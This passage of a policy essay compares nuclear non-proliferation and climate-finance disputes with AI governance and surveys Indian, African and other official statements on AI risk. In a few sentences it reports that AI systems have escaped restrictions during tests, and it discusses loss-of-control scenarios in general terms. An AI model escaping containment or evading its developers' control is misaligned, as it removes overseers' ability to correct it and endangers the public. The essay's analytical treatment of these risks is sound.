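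Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other countries would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own. Yet the treaty has 191 parties, and most have kept the Article II pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons for decades, despite their complaints. The next review conference is in 2031.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

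Everyone in the nuclear dispute knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the critics could not plausibly deny that the bomb worked and argued instead about who should have it. AI systems have escaped restrictions during tests, but none has caused a catastrophe, so a government can make the disbelief claim about AI far more easily than China could about the bomb. The nuclear record is therefore a poor guide to how common sincere disbelief about AI will be, but a better guide to the unfair-remedy claim, which governments made for decades without doubting the danger.

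American leaders could believe without contradiction that their own bombs kept the peace and that other countries' bombs would not. But losing control of an AI would threaten its builder too, so an AI treaty that exempted American laboratories would make little sense unless they were much better at safety. Countries behind in AI could therefore test a leader's warning by checking whether it asks for an exemption like the one in Article IX(3). A leader that does either doubts its own warning or strongly trusts its own engineers to keep AI under control.

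Several AI proposals borrow from the nuclear model but treat this problem differently. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In "Chips for Peace" (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with countries that join them, and stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. This plan resembles Articles I and IV and leaves the leaders in charge of the technology, so India's old objection would apply. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to be fatal, published a draft agreement. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

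Even a universal cap on the size of AI training runs could favor the companies already ahead. If negotiators set it below the size of runs already completed, those companies would own models that nobody else could lawfully match. The date of the agreement would then work much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967, which limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before then. Negotiators could avoid this by retiring the largest existing models or by giving other countries access to them.

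When countries share the benefits of a technology, recipients may divert it to dangerous uses. Canada supplied India with a reactor for peaceful research, and India used it to make plutonium for a nuclear explosion. Advanced chips or model parameters would be at least as easy to divert, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. Offering finished services would be safer than sharing the means to build them. But when the United States offered to provide peaceful nuclear explosions as a service, India called the offer atomic apartheid.

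Inspection would also be harder for AI. Making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, takes large and distinctive plants, and inspectors can weigh what comes out. A thief can copy a model's parameters in hours and leave the original in place. The nearest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chip, since only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as count them, and better algorithms keep reducing the number that a given model needs. A test explosion also showed other countries that a state had built a bomb, whereas a laboratory can train a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing.

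The attacks on Iran have made it harder to ask countries to accept inspections. Western governments accused Iran of breaking its inspection agreement, and IAEA findings supported the accusation. But other governments will also have noticed that two nuclear-armed states bombed sites under international safeguards. If the United States asked China to declare its largest data centres, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the Americans might also use the list to choose targets.

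## The climate record: disputes over who may still emit

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because for decades the danger was mainly a forecast, and most of the scientists who made it worked in countries that had grown rich by burning coal and oil. A poorer country could dispute the forecast, the proposed remedy, or both.

### Founex and Stockholm

Suspicion of environmental warnings is older than concern about climate. A United Nations paper for the 1972 Stockholm conference on the human environment acknowledged that many people in developing countries doubted that the environment mattered much beside their urgent need for growth. The organisers worried that poorer countries would stay away, so in June 1971 they brought 27 experts to Founex, near Geneva, to answer the claim that the environment was the wrong priority. In the United Nations' *Development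 and Environment* (1971), the experts agreed that the concern had come largely from the problems of industrialised countries. But they argued that poor countries had environmental problems of their own, such as dirty water and bad housing, which development would help to cure. They also warned that rich countries might use environmental product standards as a new form of protectionism.

At Stockholm the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, came close to List's image of the ladder. Down To Earth's *Looking back at Stockholm 1972* reprints her remark that the rich disapproved of India's poverty and yet "warn us against their own methods". She said that India accepted workers' rights and international norms, but that these made progress harder for a country developing now. According to a news report from the time, reprinted in The Hindu's *Mrs. Gandhi's speech at the UN* (2022), she also warned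 that poor countries should not become "museum pieces" and that a few companies or nations might turn the fight against pollution into a profitable business.

Gandhi's best-known line was "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" A writer in The Wire Science found that it is missing from the draft in the papers of P.N. Haksar, the aide who had written India's voting instructions on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gandhi apparently added it in the last few days before the speech. In the same passage she said that India did not want to damage its environment any further, though people often quote the question as a claim that growth comes first. Her government acted in line with her statement. India's parliament passed a wildlife protection law in 1972 and a water pollution law in 1974.

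Brazil's military government was more hostile. Araújo Castro, by then ambassador in Washington, wrote in 1972 that a worldwide environmental policy designed around rich countries would freeze the international order. He had said much the same about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He may have been right about the great powers' interests both times, but because he made the same accusation in both cases, it told his listeners little about how dangerous nuclear weapons or pollution were.

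### Equal shares of the atmosphere

By 1990 the argument had moved to greenhouse gases. That year the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and put Brazil, China and India in the top five, behind only the United States and the Soviet Union. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They called the idea that India and China should share the blame "environmental colonialism".

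Much of the dispute was about how to calculate each country's contribution to the build-up of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Oceans, soils and forests absorb a large part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and only the rest builds up. Each country's calculated contribution therefore depends on how much of that absorption is credited to it.

Suppose the world emits 180 units a year (a round figure, for illustration) and nature absorbs 100, so 80 build up. By Agarwal and Narain's figures, India emitted about 6 units at the time and the United States about 26. The World Resources Institute in effect divided nature's absorption among countries in proportion to their emissions, so each could subtract the same 56 per cent. That left India with 2.7 units, about 3 per cent of the build-up, and the United States with 11.6 units, about 14 per cent.

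Agarwal and Narain objected that this method credits the biggest polluters with the most absorption. They treated nature's absorptive capacity as common property and divided it equally among everyone on Earth. India had 16.2 per cent of the world's people, so it received 16.2 units, far more than it emitted. The United States had 4.7 per cent, so it received 4.7 units and exceeded its share by more than 21 units.

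| | Emits | Absorption if divided by emissions | Adds to build-up | Absorption if divided by population | Adds to build-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 0 (10.2 unused) |
| United States | 26 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 4.7 | 21.3 |

By this accounting, India had caused none of the build-up of carbon dioxide. Its methane was also within its share, at 14.4 units out of 16.2. Agarwal and Narain added that methane from a poor farmer's rice field, which keeps a family alive, should not count the same as exhaust from a rich family's car. They proposed letting countries sell their unused shares, which in this example would have given India about 10 units of carbon dioxide to sell.

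In India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, an Indian critic replied that population is unrelated to natural absorption, and that the rule would give developing countries ever larger quotas as their populations grew. The critic still saw justice in its supporters' political argument about who bears the burden of controlling emissions. Negotiators could keep the quotas from growing with population by basing each country's share on its population in a fixed year.

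Agarwal and Narain's claim that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate has a more serious problem. If India went from 6 units to 12, it would stay within its share, but the world would emit 186 units instead of 180, and nearly all of the extra 6 would build up in the atmosphere. Equal shares can settle who ought to cut emissions or pay, but emissions within a country's share can still harm the climate.

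Each side also chose the rule that suited it. Dividing nature's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide in proportion to emissions favoured the United States, while dividing it by population favoured India. Nature now absorbs roughly 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 2.5 tonnes per person. India emits a little over 2 tonnes per person from fossil fuels, China more than 8 and the United States about 14. The population rule once cleared China of blame, but China now uses more than three times its share under that rule. Chinese negotiators prefer to stress historical emissions, which still favour China over the West.

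### The 1992 convention

In 1992 governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries have to protect the climate, but developed countries should take the lead because they have emitted more and can afford more. The convention also made how far developing countries carried out their commitments depend on whether they received money and technology. By joining, India, China and Brazil accepted in law that warming was dangerous, and they also made their objection to unfair remedies part of the treaty.

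The convention listed the developed countries by name. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date, the list fixed countries' status at one moment, but it favoured the countries that were behind. Singapore, Qatar and South Korea have since grown rich without being added to the list. *Bonn climate talks* (Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2026) describes a current dispute over whether the board of a climate fund should keep the old categories. Some countries fear that new wording would let others reclassify wealthier developing countries as developed.

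Americans then also argued that the remedy was unfair. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that required the United States but not developing countries to limit emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, imposed limits on those terms, and the United States never ratified it. The 2015 Paris Agreement avoided the problem by letting each country set its own target.

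### Distrust of the science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research, drew most of its early authors from rich countries. *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, examines Brazilians who took part in the IPCC. They sometimes reasoned as members of an international profession and sometimes with Brazil's place in the world and memories of colonialism in mind. In later work on the Amazon, Lahsen found that some officials distrusted even Brazilian scientists if they worked on foreign-led projects.

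One senior Brazilian policymaker tried to assemble well-known climate scientists to reply to IPCC drafts whose data or theory conflicted with national interests. This resembles the motivated reasoning Kunda described, because the policymaker had chosen the conclusion in advance.

Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar (1999) found that India had little capacity to study climate change and that Northern interests shaped much of the agenda. Frank Biermann (2001) found that global assessments had little influence on Indian experts, partly because few Indians had helped to write them. Both studies describe doubts about whether the assessments were relevant and fair more than disbelief in warming.

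The doubts were sometimes correct. Around 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency extrapolated from European and American measurements to estimate that India's rice fields emitted about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. Indian scientists led by A.P. Mitra then measured emissions in the fields and arrived at about 4 million tonnes. They accepted the physics of methane, and their measurements improved the estimate.

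In 2007 the IPCC reported that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In November 2009 India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a paper by the retired government geologist V.K. Raina, who saw nothing abnormal in their retreat. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the 2035 date was unfounded. It came from a campaign group's report, which relied on a magazine article.

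The case does not fit the idea that the North was deceiving the South, because Pachauri was Indian, and so was the glaciologist behind the magazine article. Ramesh was right about the date, but later measurements showed the glaciers shrinking fast, so Raina's reassurance was wrong. Ramesh had also set up a network of Indian institutions to assess climate change at home, a reasonable response from a minister who distrusted foreign summaries but took the problem seriously.

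The Chinese book *Low Carbon Plot* (2010), by Gou Hongyang, presented low-carbon policy as a Western scheme to hold back China's development. Two years later Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. People in both countries could thus see the same science as the other country's trick. Gou's book sold in Chinese shops, but the Chinese government did not base its policy on it. The government had already promised in 2009 to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020.

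In 2009 Ding Zhongli, a geologist and senior figure at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked with colleagues to add up each country's emissions per person since 1900 and divide among countries what the world could still emit before 2050. They concluded that most rich countries had already used up their fair share. In a 2010 television interview, Ding attacked plans that would let people in rich countries go on emitting more than people in poor ones, and asked whether Chinese people counted as human beings.

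Ding objected to carbon budgets mainly on grounds of fairness, but he also questioned how precisely scientists could link a given amount of carbon dioxide to a rise in temperature. That doubt suited his fairness argument, since a looser link makes a strict budget harder to justify. By 2021 he was leading a large Academy study on how China could become carbon neutral. The science had improved by then, and China's government had adopted the goal, so his career alone cannot show which of these changes mattered more.

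The IPCC has since recruited more widely. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied 37 per cent of the fifth assessment's authors, 44 per cent of the sixth's and 51 per cent of those chosen in 2025 for the seventh. Its later reports discuss fairness at greater length, and in 2022 the IPCC named colonialism among the causes of vulnerability to climate change.

Objections continued after more authors from the South joined the IPCC. The Indian researchers Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman examined the emissions scenarios in its sixth assessment and found that the scenarios left much of Africa and Asia far poorer than the North in 2050. Southern authors still have to assess published research, and Northern groups built most of the models behind those scenarios.

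At COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, India and the Arab group opposed references to the IPCC in a text on research, as Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) reports. The research consortium CGIAR warned against simply calling this denial, because it often came from concerns about fairness and representation. That may be true of India, but it is less convincing for Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter that also asked negotiators to delete a promise to counter misinformation. Bangladesh, which is poor and floods easily, defended the IPCC. A week later all of these countries let through a main decision that recognised the IPCC as a source of the best available science, so the objections seem to have been partly about bargaining.

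### What moved governments

Governments became more willing to act when their own institutions could measure the problem. Brazil's space agency has tracked Amazon clearing by satellite since 1988, so officials did not have to rely on foreign figures. Clearing fell by more than 80 per cent between 2004 and 2012. In 2008 Norway promised up to $1 billion for forest protection, but well over half of the fall had already happened.

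Good data did not guarantee agreement, even as the evidence of warming grew stronger. After Brazil's government changed in 2019, President Jair Bolsonaro's administration attacked climate science and dismantled environmental rules, and Bolsonaro dismissed the head of the space agency in a dispute over its deforestation figures.

Visible damage also helped, even when warming had not caused it. In January 2013 a thick smog settled over Beijing, and the government began restricting coal in the worst-affected regions. Burning less coal also reduced carbon dioxide emissions, so China benefited immediately from a policy that the rest of the world wanted in order to limit warming. In 2014 China and the United States jointly announced climate targets.

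Cheaper technology did the most to change China's position. Solar panels fell in price by about 90 per cent during the 2010s, and Chinese companies came to make most of them. This gave Chinese officials, who once had a commercial reason to doubt the climate warnings, a commercial reason to repeat them. In 2025 China promised its first absolute cut in emissions, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. China's change of position is only weak evidence that its earlier doubts were insincere, because cutting emissions became cheaper as the science improved.

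India has followed a similar path more cautiously. In 2021 it promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2070, and by 2025 half of its electricity generating capacity used sources other than fossil fuels. But Das (2026) reports in *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans* that India rejected a pledge on electrification at the 2026 climate conference, citing economic concerns and asking for more finance. This is consistent with a government that accepts the danger and will act when it finds the cost acceptable.

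### Money before or after the promise

The agreement to protect the ozone layer, which screens out harmful sunlight, shows what happened when leading countries paid early. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. India and China stayed out. Both had large populations who did not yet own refrigerators, and they objected that rich countries had caused the damage.

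In London in 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a disputed decision needs a majority of each group. Rich countries also had to stop using CFCs more than a decade before poorer ones. China and India did well by the test of how a government responds to offers, since they had asked for money and technology and joined when the treaty provided both.

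The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, and DuPont, their largest maker, came to support controls and stood to profit from substitutes. Indian manufacturers later complained that the companies with patents on substitutes asked too much for the technology.

In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. According to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, they reached $83 billion in 2020 and passed the target only in 2022. Much of the money was loans, which the recipients have to repay.

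In 2024 governments agreed on a new climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, largely from developed countries. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and an Indian delegate called the result an "optical illusion". Gabbatiss and Lempriere report that climate finance reached a record $136.7 billion in 2024, but aid cuts, particularly by the United States, have probably reduced public spending on it substantially since. Hardly any developed countries have pledged new money for 2026 and beyond.

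Climate change was harder to address than ozone depletion because fossil fuels powered almost every economy, whereas only a few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were available. The new annual climate finance goal is more than a thousand times the Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget. Even so, rich countries could have kept their 2009 promise on time, and because they were late, developing countries have good reason to doubt the next one.

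### Carbon border taxes

The newest version of the accusation concerns the European Union's carbon border tax, officially the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. European steelmakers pay for their emissions, so without such a tax they could lose business to foreign competitors who pay nothing, and the emissions would move abroad. Importers must therefore pay a matching tax on steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods. The tax took effect in January 2026, and the EU will phase it in until 2034.

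Suppose making a tonne of Indian steel releases 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European carbon price is €80. Once the EU's carbon border tax applies in full, the importer would owe €200, less any carbon price the steelmaker already paid in India. A European steelmaker with the same emissions would also pay €200. The EU regards this as equal treatment. India can reply that "differentiated" responsibilities should mean different prices, because Europe built its steel industry when it didn't have to pay to emit carbon.

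Carbon Brief reports that at COP30 China called such measures "the new injustice", while Europe's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, described the tax as "part of our climate toolbox". David Waskow of the World Resources Institute said that trade was a "real issue" for some countries and not just a "bargaining tactic". The institute's ranking had provoked Agarwal and Narain, so he had no obvious reason to side with the accusers. The final decision set up three annual discussions and repeated the 1992 convention's statement that climate measures should not be a disguised restriction on trade.

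Rich countries' own conduct makes the accusation more persuasive. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trade's emergence at international climate talks and the limits on consensus* notes that the criticism grew while rich countries were failing to keep their finance pledges and subsidising their own green industries. Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) reports that the EU has also been retreating from some of its own climate policy. Foreigners are likely to question a government's motives when it taxes them while easing the burden on its own voters.

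The EU could protect the climate about as well by returning the revenue to poorer exporters to help them build cleaner plants, but it plans to keep most of it. Still, the tax seems to be having the effect its supporters wanted. India has been setting up a carbon market, and China extended its own to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. A country that charges its own steelmakers for their emissions keeps money that would otherwise go to Brussels.

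The dispute continued in August 2026, when environment ministers from the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, rejected carbon border taxes as trade barriers, according to Choubey's *BRICS Ministers reject carbon border adjustment mechanisms as trade barriers* (2026). At COP31 in Turkey that November, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said that the Global South could not bear the burden of historical emissions, according to Hindustan Times' *Global South cannot bear burden of historical emissions* (2026).

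COP31 ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the draft accepted that temperatures would probably pass the 1.5°C limit in the coming years, but did not call for a move away from fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on such a call. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, a campaign group that takes developing countries' side, but they also report facts that complicate their case. Some small island states and very poor countries joined the EU in pressing for the call, and many developing countries were ready to sign a text that they thought said too little about border taxes. Those countries may well be sincere in objecting to the taxes, but they did not consider the issue important enough to block a deal.

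One negotiator told the meeting that Europeans were buying African gas and that rich countries were making fossil fuel deals at the conference itself. The charge of hypocrisy against European governments was fair.

### What carries over to AI

Anyone can check the basic climate data. A government that distrusts American measurements of carbon dioxide can set up its own station and compare the results. Outsiders can also detect violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

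A few companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI and choose what to publish. Researchers in Nairobi or Delhi can experiment on open-weight models, but a danger that appears only in the strongest systems might not show up there. They therefore cannot test claims about loss of control for themselves, as Mitra's team did with claims about methane. This gives a country behind in AI a better reason to distrust AI warnings than it had to distrust climate science.

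An international AI panel modelled on the IPCC could recruit half its authors from poorer countries, but they would still have to work from whatever the AI companies released. The climate record also suggests that rich countries should pay before asking for restrictions. Governments that waited for the promised $100 billion in climate finance will be slow to accept restrictions on AI in return for a promise of shared benefits later.

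Some of the things that eased the climate dispute may not happen with AI. Governments had more than thirty years to watch climate damage grow and the price of solar panels fall. With AI, the first unmistakable evidence that developers have lost control of a system might be a catastrophe, and safer systems may not become cheaper than less safe ones.

Exemptions are also riskier for AI than for emissions. A country that keeps burning coal adds only its own share to the warming, whereas a single exempt laboratory could build a system that nobody can control. Most lagging states are nowhere near building one, but an exemption could remain in place after they catch up. In 1992, China emitted about half as much carbon dioxide as the United States. It overtook the United States around 2006, still with no binding limit. An AI agreement could avoid that mistake by tying exemptions to what a country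 is able to build and ending them when it catches up.

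## Official statements on AI risk from India, Africa, Brazil, Russia, the Gulf and France

Trump, who has called AI risk a hoax, has been blunter than Narendra Modi of India, Vladimir Putin of Russia or Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. Officials in countries behind in AI complain more about who owns the technology, who writes the rules and which problems come first. The table lists some of their main statements and the version of the accusation each most resembles.

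| Date | Speaker | Position | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Rajeev Chandrasekhar, Indian junior IT minister | A coalition of nations should shape the rules, not one or two countries | Unfair remedy |
| Nov 2023 | Omar Al Olama, Emirati AI minister | Restricting a technology out of fear leaves a region behind | Wrong priority |
| Mar 2024 | France's AI commission (appointed by the government) | France should avoid alarm and invest heavily | Wrong priority |
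| Sept 2024 | Lula | A few companies and countries are taking control of AI | None: concentration of power |
| Feb 2026 | Modi | India sees fortune in AI, not fear, and wants it shared | Wrong priority |
| 2026 | Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopian prime minister | "Our slumber" is more worrying than AI | Wrong priority |
| Sept 2026 | Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, Congolese foreign minister | Developing countries should help write the standards they receive | Unfair remedy |
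| Sept 2026 | Cyril Ramaphosa, South African president | The world should listen to AI developers' warnings | None: accepts the warning |
| Nov 2026 | Putin | Foreigners could switch off or manipulate AI that Russia depends on | None: fear of dependence |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and lists "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and France all joined the declaration, so each has officially accepted that loss of control could happen. They also got a sentence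 into it welcoming policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

The declarations then mentioned AI safety less and less. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to it at Bletchley, 14 at the Seoul summit in 2024, six in Paris in 2025 and none in New Delhi in February 2026. Lagging states were not solely responsible. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration, Washington partly because it thought Europe regulated too much. Both signed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention AI safety.

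India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsing the New Delhi declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration, and "voluntary" appears ten times. Its closest equivalent to Bletchley's warning is a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. One of the summit's working groups had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools for poorer countries, but the declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" instead.

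A government's signature on an AI declaration is a poor guide to what it believes about the risks. India, China, France and the United States all endorsed a declaration that warned of catastrophe and, 27 months later, another that did not mention it. South Africa endorsed neither, yet Ramaphosa has taken the warnings more seriously in public than most leaders who signed both. Neither declaration required much of its signatories, so a government could sign just to stay on good terms with the host.

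### India

At Bletchley, Chandrasekhar agreed with his hosts that AI needed rules. Business Today's *We should not let AI spread misinformation* (2023) reports his warning against letting innovation run ahead of regulation, as it had with online misinformation. He also cited Modi's view that a coalition of nations should drive the future of technology "rather than just one or two countries" (DT Next, 2023). That is a complaint about who decides, and someone who fully accepted the risk warning could also make it. But the danger he had in mind was smaller than the one in the declaration. In India Education Diary's *India Asserts Strong Commitment to AI Safety and Accountability* (2023), he speaks of safety, trust and accountability as ways to reduce "user harm".

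His ministry acted on that concern in March 2024, when it told large platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable AI models to Indians. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups protested.

The emphasis had changed by the time Modi opened the New Delhi summit. In PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he said that some people see fear in AI "and speak only of that fear", while others see fortune in it, as India does. He also criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, and argued that millions of young people could make AI safer if developers shared their code.

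In the same speech, Modi warned that AI without direction would bring disruption, and compared it with nuclear power, which had shown both its destructive force and its benefits. The comparison is awkward for his argument, because governments have never treated nuclear technology as something to publish and let everyone improve. India itself was long excluded from nuclear trade. Modi used the comparison to argue that people can steer a powerful technology, but did not mention how hard states had found it to agree on who should have it. He asked for transparency and "robust oversight", but did not propose inspectors or limits on the most capable models.

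In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (2026), Karthik Nachiappan, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, calls India's idea of "democratising" AI a hedge against rule-making dominated by advanced economies. If other countries come to see AI governance as a matter of cheap computing power, public services and support for many languages, they are less likely to accept rules that mainly restrict AI. That would protect India from unfavourable rules without it having to argue that the danger is small.

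Many of the analysts quoted in Oman Observer's *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026) thought Modi was making the most of a position in which India has no clear advantage over American and Chinese companies. He may still sincerely believe in a policy that suits India's position, since cheap AI services could help hundreds of millions of people there.

India acted less independently at the summit than its speeches suggested. While hosting the meeting, it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects supply chains for chips and AI. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* (2026) summarises a critique by Marília Maciel, who argues that India left many of its own priorities to working groups and voluntary schemes. A government that thought the United States was trying to hold it back would have reason to be wary of Pax Silica, but India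 seems to have judged that it could advance faster with American help.

After the International Monetary Fund described India as a second-tier AI country, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, denied that strategic advantage goes only to countries that own the largest models, Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* reports. He said that India was investing in applications, models, chips, infrastructure and energy at the same time. If he is right, a limit on model size would do India little harm, and India should find it one of the easiest safety rules to accept.

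Events in June 2026 suggested that the largest models do matter to India. Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its new model, Fable 5. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the Indian government then began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. Later that month S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant in Vaishnaw's ministry, asked the United States for assurances that access would not be cut off abruptly. According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), India wanted to build models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure, and American officials offered consistent access to trusted partners.

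The order gave Indian critics a better example than any safety speech had. Vivek Raghavan, of the Indian AI company Sarvam, had already warned of "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) argues that the restriction made his warning more credible. Raghavan sells Indian models, so he gains if Indians distrust American ones, but he was right that another government could switch off a service Indians had come to rely on.

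Other Indians accept the warnings and want to use them in bargaining. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the New Delhi think tank NatStrat, argues that India needs both a level playing field and safe development. It cites the public call for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. It also argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading companies because it supplies them with customers, talent and data. This bargaining position is stronger than Modi's in one respect, because a country that takes the danger seriously can make safety one of its demands.

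India also has an AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025. In Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, Vaishnaw describes it as a virtual network of institutions, each solving a specific technical problem, and cites deepfake detection at a university in Jodhpur as an example of Indian work. Deepfake detection is useful, but the government could not use it to determine whether a frontier model might escape its operators' control.

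### Africa

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan (2026), is the fullest survey of African positions. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, as well as the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union's continental strategy. The collection was too small and varied for automated text analysis, so Iluobe and Selvan read each document in full and rated how strongly it stressed development and how much attention it gave to safety.

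All 13 African national strategies scored high on development. On safety, two scored high (Nigeria and Morocco), four medium-high (Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda), one medium (South Africa) and six low (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia). Where governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. They rarely mentioned the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems.

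Speeches and strategies did not always match. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its leaders' speeches scored low. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with Abiy's remark, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Strategies are often the work of civil servants and foreign advisers, while speeches show what politicians think an audience wants to hear, so neither reliably shows what a government believes. Iluobe and Selvan also warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can carry out.

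Their ratings also depend on judgement. They thank people at a conference of Effective Altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI catastrophe, and a development economist might have found the balance in the same documents about right. More importantly, they did not record whether any official thought the warnings were dishonest. A government that says nothing about loss of control may distrust the people who warn of it, but it may equally have no specialists or be occupied with other problems, such as its electricity supply.

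Iluobe and Selvan argue that it is incomplete to treat safety as a luxury that poor countries can leave until later. Some of the harms have already occurred. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence governments' priorities, and on this account that influence has favoured rapid adoption in Africa. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that foreign AI companies are frightening Africans into staying behind, although a company could sell its products to Africa and still lobby against rivals there.

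African documents neglect some risks that should interest anyone who suspects the leading countries of trying to keep others behind, such as dependence on foreign technology and the concentration of power in a few companies. Kenya is an exception, because its strategy names "data colonialism", meaning the extraction of a country's data for others' profit, and the power of large platforms. In November 2024, Kenya also became the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes.

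Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, served on a UN advisory body that quantified the complaint about exclusion. In September 2024 it reported that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent initiatives on AI governance. It also recommended a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training. A country that could not afford AI might want this help whether or not it feared the technology.

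Kayikwamba Wagner made the claim that the remedy is unfair at the UN Security Council in September 2026, where Altman and Amodei also spoke. According to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), she said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users" of technology designed elsewhere. She objected to receiving standards that developing countries had not adequately helped to write, an objection that would apply even to good standards.

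Ramaphosa went further towards the companies' position. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi that month, he said the rest of the world must listen carefully to the people building the most powerful systems, who were warning of capabilities that humans might struggle to control. *Ramaphosa warns against 'reckless' AI approach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that he cited Amodei's support for outside audits and government authority. He asked for an independent international mechanism to evaluate AI, compulsory reporting of serious incidents and stronger safeguards as capabilities grow.

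He also wanted investment in AI capacity that developing countries would control, and supported Chinese President Xi Jinping's proposal for an AI "ecosystem" among the BRICS countries. His position is consistent with a sincere belief that the danger is real and the distribution unfair. It is also a good negotiating position, because independent evaluation would reduce South Africa's reliance on the companies' word. It isn't clear from the speech alone whether he would give up the safeguards or the investment if he had to choose.

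### Brazil, the BRICS and the G77

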